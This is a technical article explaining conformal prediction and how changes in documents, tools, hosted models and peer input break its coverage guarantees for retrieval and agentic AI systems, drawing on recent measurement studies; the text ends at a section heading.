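# Distribution drift in retrieval and tool use: why conformal guarantees fail for agentic AI systems

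## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and on what condition?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for limiting the error rate of a predictive model's output. The user picks a rate, say 10 percent, and gets a set of possible answers instead of one best guess. On average, the set leaves out the correct answer no more than 10 percent of the time. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onward. It works with any model, however opaque or inaccurate, and with data from any distribution, which explains much of its appeal to people who build on large language models. The guarantee requires that the labelled cases used to set it up and the cases that arrive later be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

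In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. A tool call is a request, such as a database query or a payment, that the model writes in a fixed format and ordinary software carries out. The result comes back to the model as text. An agent is a model that works in a loop, deciding after each result what to look up or do next and when to stop. A run, which many papers call a "trajectory", is everything the agent does on one task, from the request to the final answer. Documents change, vendors update their tools, and operators swap one model for another, so runs in June may not resemble the runs labelled in January. Whether a conformal guarantee still holds after such changes depends on a single step in its proof.

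### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for training the model apart from the data for setting the error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give it as a short recipe:

1. Take a trained model and define a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the candidate answer y fits the input x, according to the model. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to y will do.
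2. Collect a calibration set: n past cases with known correct answers, none of them used in training. Compute the score of the correct answer in each, which gives S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Choose the tolerated miss rate α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, that is, (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, return the answer set: every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

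Coverage is the share of cases whose answer set contains the correct answer, and a miss is a case whose set does not contain it. The guarantee is that coverage is at least 1 − α.

With n = 100 and α = 0.10, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so k is 91 and the threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 scores. The probability of covering the next case is 91/101, so the expected miss rate is 10/101, or about 0.099. Using the 90th smallest score would give a coverage probability of 90/101, or about 0.891, which is below the 0.90 target. The formula uses n + 1 because the new case has to be counted along with the old ones. With a very small calibration set, k can be larger than n, as when eight cases at α = 0.10 give k = 9. The threshold is then infinite and the answer set contains every possible answer, so the guarantee holds but the set doesn't help anyone choose between answers.

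If the scores are random noise, the prediction sets still reach their coverage, but only by being too large to be useful. Their practical value depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why it works

Sₙ₊₁ is the score that the correct answer to the new question would receive. This score exists, but the operator does not know it when the question arrives. By step 4, the answer set contains the correct answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. In that case, fewer than k calibration scores are smaller than Sₙ₊₁, so it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. The converse also holds, so we only need to find the probability that the new score has rank k or lower.

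*Here exchangeability enters: if the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have each of the ranks 1, 2, …, n + 1.*

The probability is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k in step 3. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) derives the uniform ranks from the definition of exchangeability, breaking ties with a little random noise. Without ties, coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), so it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows. With ties, coverage can be higher.

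The argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the distribution of the data. This makes the guarantee very general, but it also means that nothing else supports the guarantee when the line in italics is false. A very good model may still make few mistakes after its surroundings change, but the proof no longer bounds how many.

### An average over what?

The guarantee is marginal, which means it holds on average over cases but not necessarily for each case or subgroup. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population in which 90 percent of people belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. Answer sets that always cover the people in A and never those in B have 90 percent coverage. A customer-service agent could similarly meet its target by getting every routine question right and every refund request wrong.

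If the groups are few and known beforehand, the operator can compute a separate threshold for each from that group's own calibration cases, and the guarantee then holds within each group. This requires more labels, since at α = 0.10 every group needs at least nine cases to get a finite threshold and many more to get a useful one. Extending the guarantee to each individual input is infeasible without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that, when inputs vary continuously and the answer is a number, any method that guarantees 1 − α coverage at every input, whatever the data, must return intervals of infinite expected length.

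The 10/101 in the example is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, which is easier to overlook. In practice, the operator draws one set and uses its threshold for thousands of cases. The long-run miss rate with that threshold is fixed, and it may be much higher or lower than 10/101.

For one fixed calibration set with continuous scores, the miss probability follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of those has a known Beta distribution. In the example this is Beta(10, 91), with mean 10/101 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 45 percent of calibration sets of this size give a true miss rate above 10 percent, and about one in eighteen gives a rate above 15 percent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta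 Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, and that its tail describes how often an operator ends up with a bad calibration set.

The spread in coverage shrinks slowly with more calibration data, in proportion to one over the square root of n. With 1,000 calibration cases and the same α, coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many for most purposes. An operator who wants assurance about a particular calibration set can run the method at a slightly stricter level, calculated from the Beta distribution. The same calculation is used for certificates, which guarantee with high probability that one fixed configuration stays below a stated miss rate.

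The Beta distribution requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Exchangeable cases can depend on each other in ways that keep the calibration scores from settling around their true values, however many there are. The average guarantee then still holds, but it doesn't support any statement about the particular calibration set.

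### Controlling other kinds of failure

Besides whether the correct answer was left out, an operator may care about the share of relevant documents that a search missed, or whether the system accepted a faulty run. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to such cases by controlling the risk, meaning the expected value of a chosen loss.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration case i at setting λ. The operator then deploys the least cautious λ for which

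(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 in the numerator is the largest loss the new case could bring. There must also be a most cautious setting, such as refusing every task, at which the loss is certain to be acceptable. With n = 100, α = 0.10 and a loss of 1 for each miss, the rule allows at most nine misses in the calibration set, since 10/101 is below 0.10 and 11/101 is above it. With nine scores above it, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the same threshold that split conformal prediction gives.

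The proof compares this λ with an ideal λ, which an operator could choose only if the new case's losses were known too. At the ideal λ, the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. The computable λ is at least as cautious as the ideal one, because the operator chooses it by assuming the largest possible loss for the new case. The new case's loss is therefore no larger than at the ideal λ, provided that more caution never increases the loss.

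That proviso is the second condition of risk control, that the loss must be monotone, meaning it never rises as the filter gets stricter. A loss that counts accepted faulty runs meets this condition, since a stricter filter accepts fewer runs. The share of false claims among those an answer retains does not. If one of an answer's four claims is false and the filter drops a true one, the share rises from one quarter to one third. Angelopoulos, Bates and their co-authors construct a non-monotone loss for which the rule yields an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the operator chose.

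They repair this by replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at the given setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but if the original loss rises and falls a lot, the repaired loss is so high that the system ends up doing little. A looser repair applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each case. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this gives a lower risk curve but compares it with α directly, without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyzes the proof and finds that monotonicity matters because it keeps the chosen setting stable when one case is added to or removed from the data. This stability ensures the guarantee, so the guarantee can also hold for non-monotone losses if the rule for choosing the setting is still stable.

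Under the right conditions, the average loss is close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied risk control to a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels the model missed, and the target was α = 0.10. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 others, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits.

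### Filtering the claims in an answer

A literal answer set is useless for a system that writes prose, because nobody wants a list of every acceptable paragraph. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead treats a vague statement as the set of all the more specific statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky." A system can therefore enlarge its answer set by leaving out details, and its statement is correct if the set contains the truth.

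A model splits the answer into separate claims, each claim receives a confidence score, and the system drops the claims that score below a threshold. Setting the threshold requires labeling every claim in the n calibration answers as supported or unsupported. The nonconformity score of an answer is the highest confidence score of any unsupported claim in it. As before, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these nonconformity scores, and the rank argument still holds because each answer contributes one score. With probability at least 1 − α, a new answer will contain no unsupported claims after filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto used this method with GPT-4 and raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30 to 80 percent on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, and from 75 to 95 percent on a set of mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

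In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the method on an agent. GPT-6 Luna received a question and up to ten Wikipedia passages, decided whether to search again, up to three searches in total, and then wrote an answer. A claim scored highly if some passage was close to both the claim and the query that had found that passage. The questions came from three standard collections, 60 from each. Each group of 60 was randomly split 100 times into 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. The table gives percentages, and "supported" means that every claim left in a non-empty answer had support.

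| Question set | Supported, no filter | Answers not empty, 90% target | Supported, 90% target | Answers not empty, 95% target | Supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.4 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 36.5 | 95.2 |
| Natural Questions | 65.3 | 51.4 | 84.5 | 17.2 | 89.1 |
| TriviaQA | 85.3 | 74.4 | 89.4 | 51.2 | 95.6 |

The filter clearly helps, but at the 95 percent target on Natural Questions, five out of six questions got no answer. This is partly because the calibration set is small. With n = 30 and α = 0.05, the formula gives k = 30, so the threshold is the largest calibration score, and one confidently stated false claim among the thirty calibration answers sets it for every question. At a target of 92.5 percent, where k is 29, about twice as many answers on Natural Questions survived the filter.

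The 89.1 in the same row is below the target of 95 but does not violate the guarantee, which covers all answers together, including empty ones. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. A user who sees only the non-empty answers has no such guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a companion study of systems that search in several fixed rounds, reports a wider gap between all responses and non-empty ones. With the older model GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, 97.2 percent of all responses passed at the 95 percent target, but only 10.8 percent of all responses had any content, and just 78.5 percent of those were fully supported. Readers therefore need the share of empty answers to interpret a factuality figure from such a filter.

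These experiments measure what must be given up to obtain the guarantee when its condition, exchangeability, holds. The calibration and test cases came from one shuffled, fixed pool of questions and answers, so they were exchangeable by design. A language model judged support, so "supported" here means supported in that model's judgement.

### What exchangeability allows and forbids

A set of cases is exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and the difference matters for agents in a couple of ways.

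The steps within a case can depend on each other in any way. An agent's second search depends on what its first one found, and an early error can make every later step wrong. This dependence doesn't invalidate the guarantee if the whole run counts as one case and yields one score, because exchangeability concerns the order of the cases and doesn't restrict the steps within them. The model can likewise be an arbitrary black box, because it is part of a fixed function that turns each case into a number.

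Exchangeable cases may also depend on each other through something they share. Kuchibhotla gives the example of variables f(Xᵢ, Z), where the Xᵢ are independent draws from one distribution and Z is a single random quantity common to all of them. For an agent, Z could be the document collection it searches or the version of the model it runs on. A collection full of errors makes every run worse, but if the calibration runs and the later runs all use it, the calibration scores already include the effect of those errors and the threshold allows for it.

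If someone replaces the collection after calibration, the old runs depend on one Z and the new runs on another, so their scores generally have different distributions. Exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds. A gradual trend also breaks it. In the extreme case where every score is larger than the one before, the newest of 101 scores always has rank 101. The threshold is the score at rank 91, so the answer set always excludes the correct answer, even though the operator made no calculation errors.

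An operator can also break the condition even when nothing in the world has changed. The score function must be fixed before anyone sees the calibration labels. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a user who compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller error, and calibrates on the same cases. The guarantee no longer holds, because the user chose a model that happened to do well on those cases, and the next case did not affect the choice. A developer makes the same mistake by rewriting an agent's prompt until the calibration results look good and then setting the threshold from those results. Calibrating on fresh cases fixes the problem.

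No such fix is available in advance for changes that come after calibration. A slow trend may show up in the calibration scores if they go back far enough. An abrupt change after the last labelled case cannot appear in them, and the threshold and the nominal 90 percent coverage stay the same.

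## Which changes in documents, tools and environments break that condition?

Almost any change after calibration technically breaks exchangeability, but many changes leave coverage unchanged. Changes that lower coverage do so in different ways, and each remedy works against only some of them.

### An agent at a fuel depot

Suppose an agent answers questions from the staff of a fuel depot. It can search the depot's manuals and query a tank's fuel gauge. For each question it assigns probabilities to a few candidate answers, and a candidate's nonconformity score is one minus its probability. The calibration threshold is 0.80, so the answer set keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.20, and coverage is 90 percent.

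An employee asks for the maximum fill of tank 3. The limit in the manual is 9,000 litres, and the agent gives that answer a probability of 0.85. Then the depot lowers the limit to 8,000 litres and nobody edits the manual. The agent finds the same page and assigns the same probabilities as before, including 0.05 for 8,000 litres. The correct answer now has a score of 0.95, so the set leaves it out. This is a concept shift, a change in the correct outcome for the same input.

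Now suppose that the limit is still 9,000 litres and the manual is up to date, but the depot upgrades its search software. The new software ranks a page about tank 8 above the page about tank 3, so the agent reads the wrong page and gives 9,000 litres a probability of only 0.10. The question and its correct answer are the same as before, but the model scores that answer differently because the retrieved text has changed. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, call this a score-mechanism shift.

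A software update to the gauge can also break the condition. Tank 3 holds 5,000 litres, and the gauge used to return 5,000 in a field named "volume". After the update, it returns 1,321 in the same field because the manufacturer has switched to US gallons. The agent gives "1,321 litres" a probability of 0.90 and "5,000 litres" a probability of 0.02. Whether this is a score-mechanism shift or a concept shift depends on what we count as the input, as we will see below.

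All of this can happen without the staff asking anything new. But if the depot hires trainees who ask harder questions, the mix of inputs changes while each question keeps its correct answer. This is a covariate shift, and it can lower coverage even when every document and tool stays the same.

### When does a change lower coverage?

The outdated manual, the new ranking and the gauge update have one effect in common: the correct answer's score ends up above 0.80. For coverage, nothing else about them matters. Let t be the threshold from calibration, and let F_new(s) be the probability, under the new conditions, that the correct answer's score is at most s. The answer set contains the correct answer exactly when its score is at most t, so

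coverage after the change = F_new(t).

This formula doesn't assume exchangeability. Before the change, coverage was F_old(t), which calibration set to about 1 − α, and the loss in coverage is F_old(t) − F_new(t). Hu and Su show that this loss equals the share of cases whose scores rise above the threshold minus the share whose scores fall below it.

Suppose 15 percent of the depot's questions need the gauge, and coverage was 90 percent for these and for the rest. If the agent misses all the gauge questions after the update, overall coverage falls to 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5 percent. Suppose instead that a new edition of the manual puts its limits inside long paragraphs, and every correct answer that used to score below 0.50 now scores 0.20 higher. The distribution of scores has changed, so exchangeability no longer holds. The change is harmless, though, because no score has crossed 0.80 and coverage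 is still 90 percent.

Hu and Su measured both a drop and a rise in coverage. They calibrated four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, then showed them the same kind of questions with a made-up conversation among other models. When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, 19.8 percent of cases lost coverage and 3.2 percent gained it, so coverage fell from 90 to about 74 percent. When their answers were mixed, 2.0 percent lost coverage and 6.1 percent gained it, so coverage rose to about 94 percent.

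### Classifying the parts of an agent

How a change is classified depends on what counts as the input. An operator might say the input is the user's question, since the guarantee is supposed to be about that. Retrieved passages and tool outputs are then part of the process that produces the score. The input could instead be the question plus all the text the model reads before it answers. The table classifies changes at the depot under both definitions.

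| What changes | Example | Input is the question alone | Input includes all text the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' questions | Trainees ask harder questions | Covariate | Covariate |
| Document collection, now outdated | The limit changes and the manual does not | Concept | Concept |
| Document collection, rewritten | New edition of the manual, same limits | Score-mechanism | Covariate |
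| Index and ranking | The page about tank 8 comes first | Score-mechanism | Covariate |
| Tool interface | The gauge gets a new name and old calls return errors | Score-mechanism | Covariate |
| Tool meaning, same interface | Litres become gallons | Score-mechanism | Concept |
| Hosted model | The vendor serves a compressed version | Score-mechanism | Score-mechanism |
| Environment state | Tank 3 closes for repair, so nobody may fill it | Concept | Covariate if the agent looks up the tank's status, otherwise concept |
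| Text planted by others | Someone adds a false note to the manual | Score-mechanism | Covariate, but with no fixed new distribution |

Under the wider definition, an unchanged model gives the same scores to the same input. A new ranking only changes how often each combination of question and passage occurs. If each combination still has the same correct answer, the change is a covariate shift.

The gauge update doesn't meet that condition. Before the update, the correct answer to a question about tank 3 with a reading of 1,321 was 1,321 litres. Now the correct answer to the same question with the same reading is 5,000 litres, so the update is a concept shift under the wider definition. It isn't one under the narrower definition, because the update did not affect how much fuel is in the tank and only the model's scores moved.

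Replacing the model is a score-mechanism shift either way, because the function that turns inputs into scores is itself different. (Hu and Su define their term for changes in the surrounding context, but a replaced model has the same effect on the scores.)

The choice of what counts as the input matters most for reweighting, which is designed for covariate shift and gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If the input is the question alone and the questions haven't changed, every case gets the same weight and reweighting does nothing. If the input also includes the retrieved text, the weights can reflect changes in that text, but calculating them requires an estimate of how much more common each combination of question and text has become. Hu and Su argue that planted text has no fixed frequency to estimate, because an attacker can choose different text after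 seeing the defense.

### How often do tools change?

Many recent measurements concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. Developers publish "servers", each offering one or more tools, and a public registry lists these servers by name. The protocol also changes. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) concerns server compatibility with a revision dated 28 July 2026.

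Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the registry's version history up to August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6 percent, a description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The 370 servers that had moved to a different host under an unchanged name are more worrying for an operator who relies on names. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

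These percentages make the registry look less stable than it is, because they leave out all servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed are about 21 percent of the whole registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and also found it mostly stable. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5 percent accounted for 61 percent of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of entries changed in some way, but only 3.3 percent changed their description. Compounding the typical daily rate of 1.47 percent would give 35.8 percent after 30 days, about three times the actual figure, because the same few servers keep changing. An agent's exposure to these changes therefore depends heavily on which tools it uses.

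Both studies looked at registry entries, which do not include tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the release histories of 515 servers and found that the tools changed more than the registry entries had. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. In weekly tests of a separate group of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in twelve weeks. A server that stops working at least returns an error, which an agent may notice. When Liu and colleagues had a language model simulate updates to 123 servers, adding or modifying tools hurt agents' performance badly, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference.

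The gauge's switch to gallons would not show up in any of these counts, since the name, description and interface stayed the same. To find such changes, someone has to send a tool the same request again and compare the responses. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 59 tools on 16 servers, repeating the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though every server's version number stayed the same.

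I would not read this as one tool in eight going wrong, however.

Three of the seven report the weather, so their responses should change. Another three changed only in the wording of their error messages after the team reinstalled their servers, probably because the installation pulled in a different version of a shared library. The seventh recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its difference score rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, where 0 means identical responses and 1 means the largest possible difference. The sample may understate the problem, since it consisted of read-only tools from reputable publishers and the team sent some of them only a single request.

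### Documents, environments and hosted models

The recommender is also the closest these studies come to measuring a changing document collection, since none followed a dated collection directly. Chen and colleagues attribute the recommender's changes to the documentation service behind it. They also found a documentation search tool whose ranking differed almost completely from one call to the next, but this variation is not drift if it was already present during calibration.

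Their measurements also include a change in the environment. Someone renamed a folder on the test computer, leaving behind a link to the new location. A tool that lists permitted directories then began returning two instead of one, although the tool, its version and the command that started it had not changed.

Companies that host models can alter a model without renaming it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Seven of the ten companies had at least one, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Almost all the changes affected open-weight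 models, which users might expect to be more stable because their weights are public.

The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and the companies did not confirm individual changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, flagged a later change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a failure. The same team compared several companies that served the model Kimi K2. In November 2025, one company's output distribution changed at nearly every check, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. Calibrating on one company's endpoint and deploying on another's is therefore a change of model for conformal purposes, even if the model's name is the same. Neither team measured the scores of correct answers,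 so their results show that F_new can differ from F_old but not by how much at the threshold.

Hidden instructions appear to be rare in the descriptions of published tools. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found none, though a search for known patterns would miss disguised instructions. A low average rate is only limited reassurance, because attackers choose which systems to target.

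### Dependence within a run and between runs

The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the whole run counts as one case. Opoku and Banahene (2026) use this in *ToolChain-CRC* to prove a risk guarantee for agents that requires exchangeability only across complete runs.

That requirement can fail if something carries over from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues tested a simple tool that adds a fixed amount to a running total with every call. The same request gets a different response each time, depending on how many calls came before. If an agent's runs share such a tool, run 500 meets a state that none of the first 100 runs could have met. Starting each test from a fresh copy of the tool made the responses repeatable again. (Changes that the agent itself causes get a section of their own later.)

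Coverage also depends on the pattern of change over time. In the eleven weeks of measurements, the weather forecast varied within a band, without a trend. Calibration runs spread over several weeks would contain much the same variation, so coverage should stay near its target even though neighbouring days resemble each other and exact exchangeability fails. The reinstalled tools changed once and then stayed the same, so a single new calibration could fix the problem. The documentation recommender kept moving away from its starting point for almost eight weeks, so a threshold set at any time in that period would have been based on responses that were already going out of date.

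### Why is there no free repair?

After a change, the depot's operator still sees the questions, the retrieved text and the score of every candidate answer, but doesn't see which candidate is correct, so F_new(t) is unknown. A short argument shows that no other rule can maintain the guarantee without that information.

Suppose every question has four candidate answers, A to D, and a rule guarantees 90 percent coverage no matter what has changed. If A is now the correct answer to every question, the rule must include A at least 90 percent of the time. The same applies if the correct answer is always B, always C or always D. The old labels, the new questions and the retrieved text can be identical in all four cases, so the rule must behave the same way in each. It must therefore include every candidate at least 90 percent of the time, which means its sets must contain at least 4 × 0.90 = 3.6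 of the four candidates on average.

The same problem applies to a rule that accepts or rejects whole runs. Suppose the probability of accepting a faulty run must be at most 10 percent. If every new run may be faulty, the rule can accept at most 10 percent of runs, and without further information, that limit applies even when every run is fine.

No real update to a fuel gauge would make A the correct answer to every question, but ruling out such changes already assumes something about how the new conditions relate to the old ones, and the argument shows that some such assumption is necessary. Covariate shift is one assumption that rules them out, because under it the same input still has the same correct outcome. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that this holds. When the depot lowered the fill limit and left the manual alone, the questions, the page and all the scores stayed the same, so monitoring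 them could not have revealed the change.

Opoku and Banahene accept this limit for agents. Their extension to drift assumes that groups of runs with similar recorded features have similar risk, and they warn that the resulting bound is less useful if those features miss an important source of failure. At the depot, features that left out the gauge's unit would have this defect.

The alternative to an assumption is feedback in the form of correct answers from the new conditions. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe the options for each situation. If the shift is known, weighting the calibration cases can account for it. If it is unknown but mild, a different weighting makes the answer sets more robust. If it is unknown and may be large or sudden, neither approach is reliable, and the remaining option is to adjust the threshold online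 as correct answers come in. The guarantee is then weaker because it covers the average over the whole stream of cases, not the next case in particular.

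## How much reliability is lost when the condition fails?

The proof sets no limit on the loss of coverage once exchangeability fails, so the loss has to be measured. In tests on language models so far, coverage has dropped by between three and nearly seventy percentage points, though a few of the changes tested have raised it. Two studies from 2026 come closest to an agent's situation. In one, a model writes answers from a reference text, and in the other, models read other agents' opinions before they answer.

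### A threshold from another model's answers

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the claim filter described earlier, which splits an answer into claims and drops those with low confidence scores. (A different team ran the eleven-week test of tools.) The tasks were short biographies from FActScore, competition problems from MATH, and real search queries from Natural Questions. They measured factuality as the share of answers, including empty ones, in which every remaining claim has support.

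The team filtered the same answers with two thresholds, one set using 50 human-annotated GPT-4 examples published by Mohri and Hashimoto, and the other using the tested model's own answers to 50 questions. When Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote the answers, factuality could fall below target with the GPT-4 threshold, especially at high targets, and the drop was large in mathematics. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote them, factuality with that threshold often fell short on all three question sets. A likely reason is that the models make different mistakes. If GPT-4's false claims tend to get low scores, a threshold just high enough to remove them will let through a small model's higher-scoring false claims.

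Some scorers kept Qwen3-4B's answers at the target, but only by discarding many true claims, and they did worse with Llama. Chen and colleagues plot these results without giving percentages, so the plots show the direction of the loss more clearly than its size. A small shortfall could also be due to chance, because with 50 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points even when the data distribution hasn't changed.

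### False claims in place of true ones

In a second experiment, the team set the threshold using unaltered answers, then had GPT-5 nano replace 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. To ensure the replacements were convincing, the team kept a false claim only if a model judged that it might have made the same mistake.

Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. In mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10 percent, since changing a single number can make a step wrong. The drop is partly because one false claim that gets past the filter makes the whole answer fail. Suppose an answer has twenty claims and the filter misses each planted false claim with a 10 percent chance, independently of the others. Then 19 percent of answers fail with two planted claims, 41 percent with five, and 65 percent with ten, even though the filter is no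 worse at judging any single claim.

Chen and colleagues then planted false claims in the calibration answers too, while holding the share in the test answers at 25 percent. Factuality stayed far below target when the calibration share was 10 percent, but returned to the target when it was also 25 percent. An operator would therefore have to know roughly what share of false claims to expect, and overestimating it makes the filter even stricter.

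Many more answers came out empty when both sets contained 25 percent false claims than when neither contained any, and the increase was largest in mathematics. The threshold has to be higher than the scores of convincing false claims, so it also removes the many true claims that score no higher. New calibration data can correct the threshold, but it can't make the scorer better at telling true claims from false ones.

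These experiments assume a perfect retriever, because every model received a text that was sufficient to answer the question. For Natural Questions this was the passage that human annotators had marked as the answer, and for MATH it was background knowledge that GPT-5 nano had written for the problem. No document was outdated, missing or ranked too low, so all the losses came from changes in the claims. An agent can also read the wrong page, such as the one about tank 8 instead of tank 3. That page will support the agent's wrong answer, so the false claim may get a high score. The experiments don't measure how much this would lower factuality.

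The labels are also noisy. GPT-5 nano decided which claims had support, and on a sample of 200 claims it agreed with one graduate student on 76.5 percent and with another on 77 percent. The students agreed with each other on only 73 percent, so the model was about as reliable as a person. But a factuality of exactly 90 percent means less when people disagree on about a quarter of the labels.

### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

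In the experiment by Hu and Su described earlier, coverage fell from 90 to about 74 percent when an invented conversation made other models seem to agree on a wrong answer. The conversation had six lines, one from each of six named speakers, all favouring the same wrong option. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Three runs with fresh conversations gave coverage between 73.5 and 74.2 percent, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of one conversation.

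In total, 23 percent of items either left coverage or entered it, considerably more than the net loss of 16.6 points. Even when all the speakers gave the right answer, 3.9 percent of items left coverage and 7.3 percent entered it, so coverage rose to 93.5 percent.

Raising the target from 90 to 95 percent reduced the loss in percentage points, but the miss rate still grew by a similar factor. At the 95 percent target, coverage fell to 86.4 percent, so the miss rate was 13.6 percent instead of 5 percent, or 2.7 times the intended rate. At the 90 percent target, it was 2.6 times the intended rate. The loss disappeared at a target of 99 percent, but only because the answer sets then contained nearly every option.

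When each model's threshold was set from its own scores, coverage under pressure was 90 percent for Gemma-2-9B, 74 for Mistral-7B, 72 for Llama-3.1-8B and 61 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' solo answers would not have predicted these differences. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer almost the same average probability when alone, about 0.75 and 0.77, but the invented conversation lowered Gemma's by 0.15 and Qwen's by 0.75. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was no safer, with 63 percent coverage after the conversation, although it had been the most confident model before it. In a wider test with six small models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8 percent.

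### What the average hides

To see which questions lose coverage, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and treated the result as a single system. They sorted the questions by the probability that this system, without any peers, gave the correct answer. The table shows coverage in percent, and its last column shows each group's contribution to the overall change, calculated from the group's size.

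| Probability of the correct answer, without peers | Coverage without peers | Coverage with wrong peers | Contribution to the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 13.4 | 23.6 | +1.0 |
| Second-lowest tenth | 87.3 | 47.4 | −4.0 |
| Next fifth | 100.0 | 70.7 | −5.9 |
| Next three tenths | 100.0 | 84.3 | −4.7 |
| Highest three tenths | 100.0 | 97.3 | −0.8 |
| All questions | 90.1 | 75.7 | −14.4 |

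Where the system was very sure of the correct answer, peers rarely moved its score far enough to cross the threshold. In the second-lowest tenth, the correct answer was barely inside the prediction set, and a small change in its score was enough to remove it. In the lowest tenth, coverage was already low, and the system was usually confident in a wrong answer of its own. When peers drew probability away from that answer, some of it went to the correct one.

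An operator who tracks only overall coverage sees 76 percent and may not suspect that coverage for one group of difficult questions is 47.4 percent. Computing coverage for that group requires the correct answers, because they define the groups. The 47.4 percent is imprecise because the experiment used about 300 distinct questions, or only about 30 in each tenth. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, since coverage in the corresponding group fell for all four models, by 10 to 51 points.

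### Why weights on the questions cannot help

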